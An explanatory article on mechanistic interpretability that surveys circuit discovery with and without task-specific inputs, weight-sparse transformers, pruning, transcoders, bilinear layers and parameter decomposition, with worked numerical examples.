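# Interpreting neural circuits without task-specific inputs

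## Circuits, and why one might look for them without a task

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining the numbers inside it as well as its behaviour. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a small part of a network, made of units and the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark. Researchers usually find a circuit by choosing a task, collecting inputs for it, and keeping the parts of the network that matter on those inputs. In task-free interpretation, they instead label a network's units and connections using the weights and general text or images, trace the connections between units, and only then try to work out what the connected parts compute. Much of the direct evidence on whether this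 works dates from 2026.

### A transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as two additions, leaving out the normalisation steps:

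$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is the multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Both modules only add their outputs to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the input token's vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

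Each attention module consists of several heads. A head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. How well one position's query matches another's key determines how much of the second position's value the head carries to the first. The individual coordinates of these vectors are called attention channels, and those of the residual stream are called residual channels. An MLP block consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of residual channels, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of the result back to the stream.

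A transformer can be described as a graph. In the finest-grained version, used in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one residual channel at the point where a component reads or writes it, and an edge is one nonzero weight joining two nodes. Other researchers use whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, or features that a second network has learned to pick out. A circuit is a set of nodes and edges said to carry out a particular computation.

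For example, suppose a model of program code has a residual channel A that is high at an opening bracket and a channel B that is high inside a comment. A neuron reads A with weight 2 and B with weight −4, sets negative sums to zero, and writes to channel C with weight 0.5. At a bracket in ordinary code, A is 3 and B is 0, so the neuron's value is 6 and it adds 3 to C. At a bracket inside a comment, A is 3 and B is 2, so the sum is 6 − 8 = −2 and the neuron adds nothing to C. The neuron therefore responds to opening brackets in code but not in comments. As a circuit, it has four nodes (two reads, the neuron, and one write) and three edges.

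Ablation means removing a node or an edge, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what changes. Setting the edge from B to zero makes the neuron give 6 inside comments too. The same ablation changes nothing in ordinary code, because B is already zero there. If the ablation instead uses B's average over general text, say, 0.5, the neuron gives 4 in both places. How important the edge appears therefore depends on the inputs and on the replacement value.

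Superposition means storing more concepts or connections than there are dimensions, so that they overlap. Suppose the network must also record semicolons but has no spare channel, so it adds 2 to A and 0.5 to B for each one. The neuron then computes 4 − 2 = 2 and fires at a semicolon, even though there is no bracket. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are common, but they can also arise in networks with room for every concept.

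### Starting from a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure and call it hypothesis-driven. The researcher first chooses a task. One much-studied task is indirect object identification, in which Mary and John go to the store, John gives an apple to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". The researcher then writes a few hundred such prompts with their right answers, and often a corrupted version of each prompt that leaves out the decisive information.

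The researcher then scores the model's parts. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the original prompt and a paired prompt, runs it again with one component's value swapped between them, and measures how much the answer changes. ACDC patches one edge at a time and drops every edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once. Gao and colleagues instead train an on/off switch for every node, rewarding low task error and few nodes left on.

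With attribution scores, the last step is to average over the examples and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that does the job on fresh prompts. "Doing the job" has a number attached, called faithfulness. Rai and colleagues use

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit's components ablated too. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Researchers generally ask for 0.8 or more.

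Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods like ACDC find the subgraph relevant to a task fixed in advance but do not describe what its parts do. They also distinguish between taking a network apart to ask what role each component has and starting from a concept to look for components that fit it. Task-free interpretation takes the first approach.

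### How the inputs shape the circuit

A task is a person's idea of what the model might be doing, and the model may divide its work differently. Rai and colleagues tested such a case by mixing two unrelated tasks in equal parts, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and looking for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The circuits found for the separate tasks did poorly on each other's task. The addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Yet the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, no worse than the separate circuits on their own tasks. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 2% to neither. One could not tell from its high faithfulness that the dataset contained two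 mechanisms.

A second objection is that one component can have different jobs on different inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) stress this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, where they argue for descriptions that hold across all of the training data. The bracket neuron above is a mild case. If the prompts contained no comments, zero ablation would give no reason to keep the edge from channel B, and the resulting circuit would describe a plain bracket detector. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem with paired prompts in a task where the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The variable's name differed between pairs but not within them, so swapping values within a pair could not reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

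Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task to test how much a circuit changes when the task stays fixed and only the words change. The model sees five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and the same five tokens again, and must produce the target. They sorted tokens by how often they occur in the pretraining data, chose four frequency bands with matched word lengths, and added a control condition that draws on all four bands in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with fresh tokens, which produced 75 circuits.

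Judged by their edges, the circuits look specialised, though token frequency itself has only a small effect. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band share more edges than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer tokens are bigger. In the largest model, only 15.4% of all the edges found appear in every condition. Overlap in that model (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) is 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so two circuits from the same band differ almost as much as two from different bands.

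The functional tests suggest a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured accuracy on every band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on the band they came from. Edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. In those models, transplanting the internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another made the output follow the transplanted target at least 94% of the time.

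To check whether the tests could have missed a real difference, they trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. An opening cue token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Six of the models learned both rules and used different components for each, according to a separate ablation check. In these six, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (a transfer score of −0.056, where 1 would mean equal help). A smaller repeat of the frequency experiment, on subject–verb agreement, again produced circuits with different edges that worked across frequency bands, but the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. The study's nodes are whole heads and MLP blocks, so features inside a component could still be specialised.

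Lenient testing can inflate a circuit's measured accuracy. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if any of its edges is in the circuit. Under that rule, the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions was 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest than in a test that kept only the selected edges.

The edges found in one run therefore form one of several subgraphs that would work, which is a good reason not to call them "the" circuit. Task-led discovery can still find something real, since the copying mechanism was there every time. But different circuits do not always share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, with changes in wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's prompts, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. On the model Qwen2.5-7B,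 a circuit found with questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Extraction noise is a poor explanation for such failures, because circuits from repeated extractions in the Pythia experiments transferred almost perfectly even when they shared few edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines variation between single inputs by extracting a circuit for each one before forming a consensus.

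### What "without a task" can mean

In the strictest sense, working without task-specific inputs means using only the weights and no inputs at all. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that relates images to text, by splitting its weight matrices into their main directions. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model another network's weights as text, but no way to run that network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Anthropic's model Claude, also rules out running the network in most of its tests. Weights alone do carry information about circuits. For example, multiplying the matrices of attention heads in different layers shows how one head's output can feed another.

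A weaker meaning is that the researcher runs the network on general data but doesn't single out a task. For example, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove a single weight and look for the inputs, across the training distribution, on which the model's predictions change.

Letting an algorithm sort out the behaviours in a dataset relies even less on a specified task. Rai and colleagues group prompts by which edges matter for each one. The algorithm doesn't need the prompts to be labelled by group, but in their experiments the prompts came from tasks that people had chosen.

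These meanings can apply to different steps of the same method, so a claim that a method needs no data, or no task, may cover only one step. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses general web text to fit a sparse replacement for a model's weights, and one experiment uses no text at all. But the method still uses task examples to extract the circuits, such as 600 training and 200 test prompts for indirect object identification.

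Most task-free methods for language models are task-free in the middle sense. They need general text to determine when a node is active, and often to calculate the average value that replaces the node's activation in an ablation.

### The proposal, and what it gives up

Gao and colleagues suggested a task-free approach for transformers trained to have nearly all their weights at zero. Once someone has related the nodes to natural concepts, one could "extract relevant circuits by directly inspecting their edges". For example, a reader who knows what the bracket neuron's channels A, B and C stand for can see from the weights 2, −4 and 0.5 that the neuron passes on brackets except in comments, without having thought of a task about brackets. The reader can see the edge from B even if no prompt contains a comment.

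This was a proposal, not a result. The researchers found their circuits by pruning on 20 hand-written Python tasks. They worked out three of these circuits by hand, and thought that one could probably be understood without task data but that the other two would be difficult to understand that way. In support of the first step, relating nodes to concepts, they observed that randomly chosen nodes seem somewhat interpretable.

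Task-led work has a clear target and a clear test, and the proposal starts without either. With a dataset, a researcher can remove the circuit and see whether the behaviour fails, or remove everything else and see whether it survives. In the Pythia copying experiments, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to exactly zero in 69 of 75 cases, and every circuit beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges. Shared datasets also let researchers compare discovery methods. A circuit assembled from labelled nodes comes with no dataset, so whoever proposes it has to predict what the model should do because of it, then find or write inputs on which that prediction could fail.

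## Networks trained to have few connections

A reader can follow a circuit from its weights only if each node has few connections. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every residual channel. Gao and colleagues therefore trained transformers in which nearly all weights are exactly zero. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, describes the goal as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

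### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with some changes. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels and read up to 256 tokens at a time. They learn to predict the next token of Python code, which Gao and colleagues generated with two larger models.

In each training step, the AdamW optimiser first adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the prediction error, as usual. The training program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix and applies the rule to token embeddings and biases too. The number of nonzero weights is called $L_0$.

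Suppose a matrix has eight weights and only two may be nonzero. If an update produces 0.31, −0.28, 0.05 and five smaller weights, training keeps 0.31 and −0.28 and sets the rest to zero. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a removed connection can return. If the −0.28 weight later shrinks to −0.01 and an update moves one of the zeroed weights to 0.02, training keeps the 0.02 weight and zeroes the −0.01 weight.

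Training starts with all weights in use, and $L_0$, the number of nonzero weights, falls linearly over the first half. In the sparsest models it ends at about 1 weight in 1,000. With a linear decline, the share of remaining weights removed at each step grows sharply near the end. Half the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through training, but the fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 takes only 5% of training. That may be why the largest, sparsest models did better when the decline lasted 80% of training. Jacob Drori, who repeated the method on short English stories in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), got a slightly lower loss with an exponential decline, which is gentler at the end. The learning rate also has to rise as weights disappear, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L_0}$. Without that change, Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from a gradual decline.

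As an exception, each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights, to reduce the number of dead neurons, which never activate. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would do this again. It makes the loss worse, and it may keep useless neurons active, which would make randomly chosen nodes look less interpretable. This matters more for task-free work than for pruning on a task, because someone who labels every node has to deal with the useless ones too.

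### Changes to the architecture

The models also have mild activation sparsity. Wherever a component reads, computes or writes values, the model keeps the quarter with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse again.

Several other changes give the remaining numbers a simpler meaning. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each component reads it, often with a method called LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average over all channels. A channel at zero then no longer reads as zero. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square:

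$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of channels. RMSNorm keeps zero at zero, so a reader can interpret a zero as an empty channel. Its learned scaling factors can also be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices without adding nonzero weights.

Some of the models have attention sinks. In standard attention, a head's attention weights over earlier tokens must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to find still has to attend to something. A sink adds a learned constant $b$ to the denominator:

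$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$. If all the matches are weak compared with $b$, the head attends to almost nothing. Gao and colleagues found that sinks gave cleaner attention circuits at little cost in loss.

The heads are small, with 16 channels in most experiments. The researchers have the impression, which they call anecdotal, that small heads are more likely to perform a single function.

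The bigram table is the model's only large dense part. It has a row for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, and the row for the latest token lists a fixed amount to add to each possible next token's score. Without the table, the model would have to use some of its scarce weights to store facts such as which token usually follows "import". The table has about four million entries, but each one is easy to interpret.

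### Activation, circuit and weight sparsity

The word "sparse" can refer to different properties, and a network can have one without the others. A short post by someone who worked on the weight-sparse models, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes three of them. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero.

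In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model with sparse activations but dense weights. Each of its five MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active pass on a value at any token. To test whether the neurons have describable meanings, the researchers had another language model describe each neuron from the texts that activate it most strongly, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new texts. Over 100 random neurons, the predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Activation sparsity therefore makes neurons much easier to label, but it does little to simplify the connections between them, because every neuron still has 256 input and 256 output weights.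 To find circuits, Korznikov and colleagues had to rank neurons by their effect on one prompt at a time.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues seek circuit sparsity in a dense model, in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a vector of activations as a few active features from a large set. They train one on the input of an MLP block and one on its output, together, so that each output feature depends on few input features. The measure of dependence is the Jacobian,

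$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial s^{\text{in}}_j}$$

which gives the change in output feature $i$ for a small change in input feature $j$. If $k$ features are active on each side, at most $k^2$ entries are nonzero at a given token, and the training pushes most of those towards zero. But the Jacobian describes the block near one particular input. Two features with no link at one token may have a link at another.

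A zero weight is zero on every input. Weight sparsity therefore brings circuit sparsity with it, provided that the neurons and residual channels themselves serve as the features. It also removes a problem that dense networks have even when someone has found good features for them. Suppose three unrelated features have to pass through two channels, and each should come out unchanged. The network can represent them as three directions 120° apart. To find how strongly each feature affects each output, one multiplies the matrix $W$ that writes them into the channels by the matrix that reads them out again:

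$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of 1 perform the computation, while the entries of −½ link unrelated features and exist only because three features share two channels. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such entries, called interference weights, in small artificial models in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. A real network has a great many candidates for interference weights. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* expands a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into roughly 331 million direct effects between its parts.

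With three channels, each feature can have its own, so the matrix needs only its three diagonal entries and the other six can be exactly zero. Weight-sparse training favours this arrangement, using a very wide network in which each connection is a single stored weight. If the weight between two nodes is zero, neither can affect the other directly, whatever the input. Crowding no longer creates connections, so nobody has to distinguish its side effects from real connections.

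The guarantee covers nodes, and a node does not always correspond to one concept. An unrelated concept can still reach a neuron through a nonzero weight, as in the earlier example of semicolons stored on the bracket channel. Gao and colleagues still find concepts spread over several nodes that also have other functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that models may benefit from a little superposition among small groups of nodes, or that the networks are still too narrow. Training also keeps weights based only on their size, so a surviving weight may not be useful.

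### What the zeros cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model of comparable capability. The post on the kinds of sparsity calls this a "terrible cost" and treats the need to train a new model as a drawback, but one worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

These networks take a lot of computation to train, mainly because current chips handle scattered zeros poorly. An Nvidia H100 processor can do about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second in its matrix multiplication units, and about 60 trillion in its other units. The matrix units work on solid blocks of numbers. When the nonzero weights sit at irregular positions, the chip must either multiply blocks made up mostly of zeros or fetch the weights one by one and use the slower units. Gao and colleagues found the slower units worthwhile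 only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Training also starts from a dense network, and the optimiser needs a gradient and running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Gao and colleagues expect better software to recover only part of the lost efficiency. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to send each weight to its own place.

If the total number of weights stays fixed, making fewer of them nonzero also makes the model worse at predicting text, though its circuits get smaller. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves prediction and makes the circuits smaller. A wider network has more possible positions for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per node. Choosing the positions of $L_0$ nonzero weights among $N$ takes on the order of $L_0 \log N$ bits, so the positions can store more information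 as $N$ grows. However, the added weights take compute even though nearly all of them are zero.

Longer training doesn't make the models easier to read in the same way. Under the same limit on nonzero weights, training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The method has also been limited to small models. Gao and colleagues could not get past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. By comparison, the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, nearly all of them nonzero. Barez and colleagues still listed both this size limit and the extra compute as unsolved in November 2026. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable models, but they hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look in them for patterns that recur in larger dense models.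 They also train some sparse models with bridges, which translate between a sparse model's activations and those of a dense one.

### Adding sparsity to a trained network

Removing most of the weights from a finished model would take much less compute than training a sparse one. Engineers already do this, which they call pruning, to make models smaller. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether pruning also makes models easier to interpret, using DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The main pruning method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by its typical input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, then trained each model further to recover accuracy. Accuracy stayed within a few points of the original with 70% of the weights removed, and fell by about twenty points with 90% removed.

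Pruning made the MLP blocks more modular. Zhang measured how cleanly each block splits into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them, compared with a shuffled copy of the same weights. The score rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70% pruning and 1.03 at 90%. Most of the gain came from which weights were removed. When the shuffled copies kept the zeros in the same places, the score at 70% was only 0.33.

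Pruning did not make the circuits simpler. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class when all other nodes are set to their average values. Among circuits that reproduced their models equally well, those in the dense model used 15.0% of its nodes on average, and those in the pruned models used 15.6 to 15.9%. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many nodes as before pruning. A dense model that had the extra training but no pruning also needed slightly more nodes than the original, but fewer than the pruned models. Pruned models are sensitive to ablation, which might inflate their circuits. With a different replacement value, the difference disappeared in one of the 90% models, but pruning did not make circuits clearly smaller in any of the tests.

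The pruned circuits have about 3 times fewer weights when 70% of the model's weights are removed, and 9 times fewer at 90%. They shrank because the whole network did, since removing 70% of the weights from any fixed set of nodes leaves about 3.3 times fewer, and removing 90% leaves 10 times fewer. The circuits also remained far too large to read, as 15% of this model's nodes is about 11,000.

The circuits seem to contain what each class depends on. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without further training, then restored the pruned weights that were in a class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

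Other ways of adding sparsity later have done better. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave the weights dense and reduce the links between tokens. An edge in their work is a link through which a head carries information from one token to another on a given text. They add a gate to each possible link, which is open or closed at random with a probability that depends on how well the query matches the key. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the prediction loss stays below a chosen limit:

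$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the prediction loss and $\tau$ is the limit. The pressure to close gates grows while the loss is under the limit and eases when it goes over.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. For a text of 512 tokens, that is roughly one or two links per token in each head. Draye and colleagues needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than in the original models to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on several standard tasks. On a copying prompt, GPT-2 needed 9 heads instead of 61, and those heads had a cleaner pattern, with each token attending to one earlier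 token at a fixed distance.

Here the method that takes less compute made the routing of information easier to follow, at a scale that weight-sparse training has not approached. It is less useful without a task, because a closed gate shows only that a head carried nothing between two tokens in this text, and the same gate may be open in another. The weights that determine what a head attends to and how the MLP blocks process the result remain as dense as before.

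*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* keeps the trained computation but divides it into new units by approximating a dense weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit consists of a column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$, and it reads a few of the original coordinates and writes to a few others. The method was compared with methods that train a replacement, in cases where the resulting models predicted text about equally well. Circuits made of the new units reached the same test scores with fewer active edges, on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Exact factorisations with dense factors, used as a control, did not give the same reduction, so the zeros matter and not only the change of units. However, the coordinates that a unit reads and writes are still those of the dense model, and each may carry several concepts.

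### Smaller circuits and readable ones

Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised in another way. The results above fit this idea but don't isolate it. Gao and colleagues' rule is itself a form of pruning, repeated after every training step, with the network free to adapt each time. Their sparsest models are also much sparser than the vision transformer, in which a hidden unit at 90% sparsity still has about 77 of its 768 input connections, a lot to interpret. The comparison is also between a model for images and models for code. As Zhang notes, the missing test is to train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

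Zhang's result is also a reason to check what a study of sparse training counts. Gao and colleagues report circuits about 16 times smaller than in dense models with similar loss, but they count edges, and a network with fewer weights has fewer edges almost everywhere. Drori's replication counts nodes. Its sparse models have far more nodes available, with 1,024 to 4,096 residual channels against 128 in the dense model. All three sparse models still needed fewer nodes than the dense one on two of the three language tasks, and two of them needed fewer on the third. Drori's objections to these circuits concern the pruning method that extracts them, not the sparse training. The remaining connections are also easier to describe individually. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense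 ones.

Making a network sparser can also shrink its circuits while making them harder to read in another way. Gao and colleagues replaced every node in their circuits with a two-level switch to test whether it matters how strongly a node is active or only whether it is. The results were noisy, but among models with the same total number of weights, those with more nonzero weights were generally more robust to the switches. Sparser networks therefore had smaller circuits, but the exact values of their nodes tended to matter more. For example, one node in the circuit that counts nested brackets takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so a label that describes only when the node is active would omit the nesting depth.

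## Choosing units in a network that is already trained

Weight-sparse training aims to make a network's own neurons and channels usable as nodes. Nearly all models in use are dense, however, and tracing circuits in a dense model requires first deciding what its nodes are. MLP neurons are the obvious candidates, but for several years most researchers thought them a poor choice because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers therefore developed other units, mostly by training a second model or by splitting up the weights. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons are a better choice than the field had believed.

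### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer that learns to imitate an MLP block. It receives the block's input and has to produce the block's output. Researchers call its hidden units features. For an input $x$, feature $i$ has the activation $a_i$, and the features together produce $\hat y$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(e_i \cdot x), \qquad \hat y = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

The encoder vector $e_i$ determines what the feature responds to, and the decoder vector $d_i$ determines what it adds to the output. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 1, a feature with $e_i \cdot x = 3$ adds $3d_i$ to the output, and one with $e_i \cdot x = 0.6$ adds nothing. Training on general text reduces the difference between $\hat y$ and the block's real output while penalizing feature activity. A transcoder can have many more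 features than the block has neurons, so each feature can be more specific.

The edge between two features is a virtual weight. In the simplest case, this weight is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. If the weight is 0.5 and the earlier feature's activation is 3, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one:

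$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A single node can then represent a concept that several layers would otherwise pass along, so circuits become much simpler. The researchers trained these transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all the MLP blocks, the model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

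To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The error nodes make the resulting model reproduce the original model's output exactly, but it can still use different mechanisms. The researchers therefore change features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. They report that it generally does, with some deviations.

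Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for outputting each word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts by changing where the heads attend.

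The graphs also describe one prompt at a time. Reading the virtual weights for all prompts at once would be closer to task-free interpretation, but interference makes many of these weights hard to understand. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team, which built these transcoders, has since moved from trying to decompose models fully towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

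### Features on both sides of a block

A transcoder replaces the MLP block, whereas the Jacobian sparse autoencoders of Farnik and colleagues keep it and learn features for its input and output. The Jacobian, which links the two sets of features, follows from the chain rule. For the features active at a token,

$$J = E_{\mathrm{out}}\, W_2\, \mathrm{diag}(\varphi'(z))\, W_1\, D_{\mathrm{in}}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{in}}$ turns input features into ordinary activations, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the block's weights, and $E_{\mathrm{out}}$ reads the output features. Everything is fixed after training except which features are active and $\varphi'(z)$, the slopes of the neurons' nonlinear function at their current inputs $z$. If the function sets negative values to zero, each slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. This switching makes the links differ between tokens. A researcher can average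 the links over general text, but this hides the differences. The method also doesn't explain attention.

### Layers that allow exact analysis of the weights

A bilinear layer avoids the problem of changing slopes. Each of its neurons multiplies two weighted sums of the input, $(w_k \cdot x)(v_k \cdot x)$, and writes the product along a vector $d_k$. The layer has no other nonlinear step. To see what pushes the output $y$ in a chosen direction $u$, such as one that raises the score of a particular token, one can collect all the weights into a single matrix:

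$$u \cdot y = x^\top M x, \qquad M = \sum_k (u \cdot d_k)\,\tfrac12\left(w_k v_k^\top + v_k w_k^\top\right)$$

$M$ contains no activations, so this step needs no inputs at all. Because $M$ is symmetric, it also splits into perpendicular input directions $q_m$, its eigenvectors, each with a strength $\lambda_m$:

$$x^\top M x = \sum_m \lambda_m (q_m \cdot x)^2$$

The directions with the largest strengths serve as nodes, and the strengths as edges to the output.

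Suppose a layer multiplies channel A by channel B. Its matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ off the diagonal. Eigendecomposition gives the direction $(A+B)/\sqrt2$ with strength ½ and the direction $(A-B)/\sqrt2$ with strength −½. Their squares, weighted by these strengths, add up to $AB$, but both directions mix channels that are separate inputs to the layer. An exact description of the weights can therefore still use awkward units. The weights also don't show which inputs occur in practice, and the attention patterns remain nonlinear.

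Someone has to train the model with bilinear layers in the first place. Many current models, including recent ones in Alibaba's Qwen family, use a close relative called SwiGLU, whose neurons compute

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are now the neuron's two input vectors. SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative values into almost zero, so $g$ acts as a gate. The bilinear formula describes such a neuron reasonably well only when the gate is wide open.

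### Splitting the weights into components

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder consists of functions of a different form from the network's own. That makes it hard to relate a transcoder circuit to the weights that do the computing, or to predict what an edit to those weights would do. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights themselves. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the first of the three versions, looked for components as large as the whole model, so each one took as much memory as the model. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), divides each matrix into simpler pieces called subcomponents:

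$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

The vector $V_c$ determines what a subcomponent reads, and $U_c$ what it writes. The latest version, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps this form.

The subcomponents should add up to the original weights. VPD guarantees this by adding a remainder that holds whatever the subcomponents miss, and training keeps the remainder small. Each input should also need as few subcomponents as possible. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1, and a penalty pushes these numbers down.

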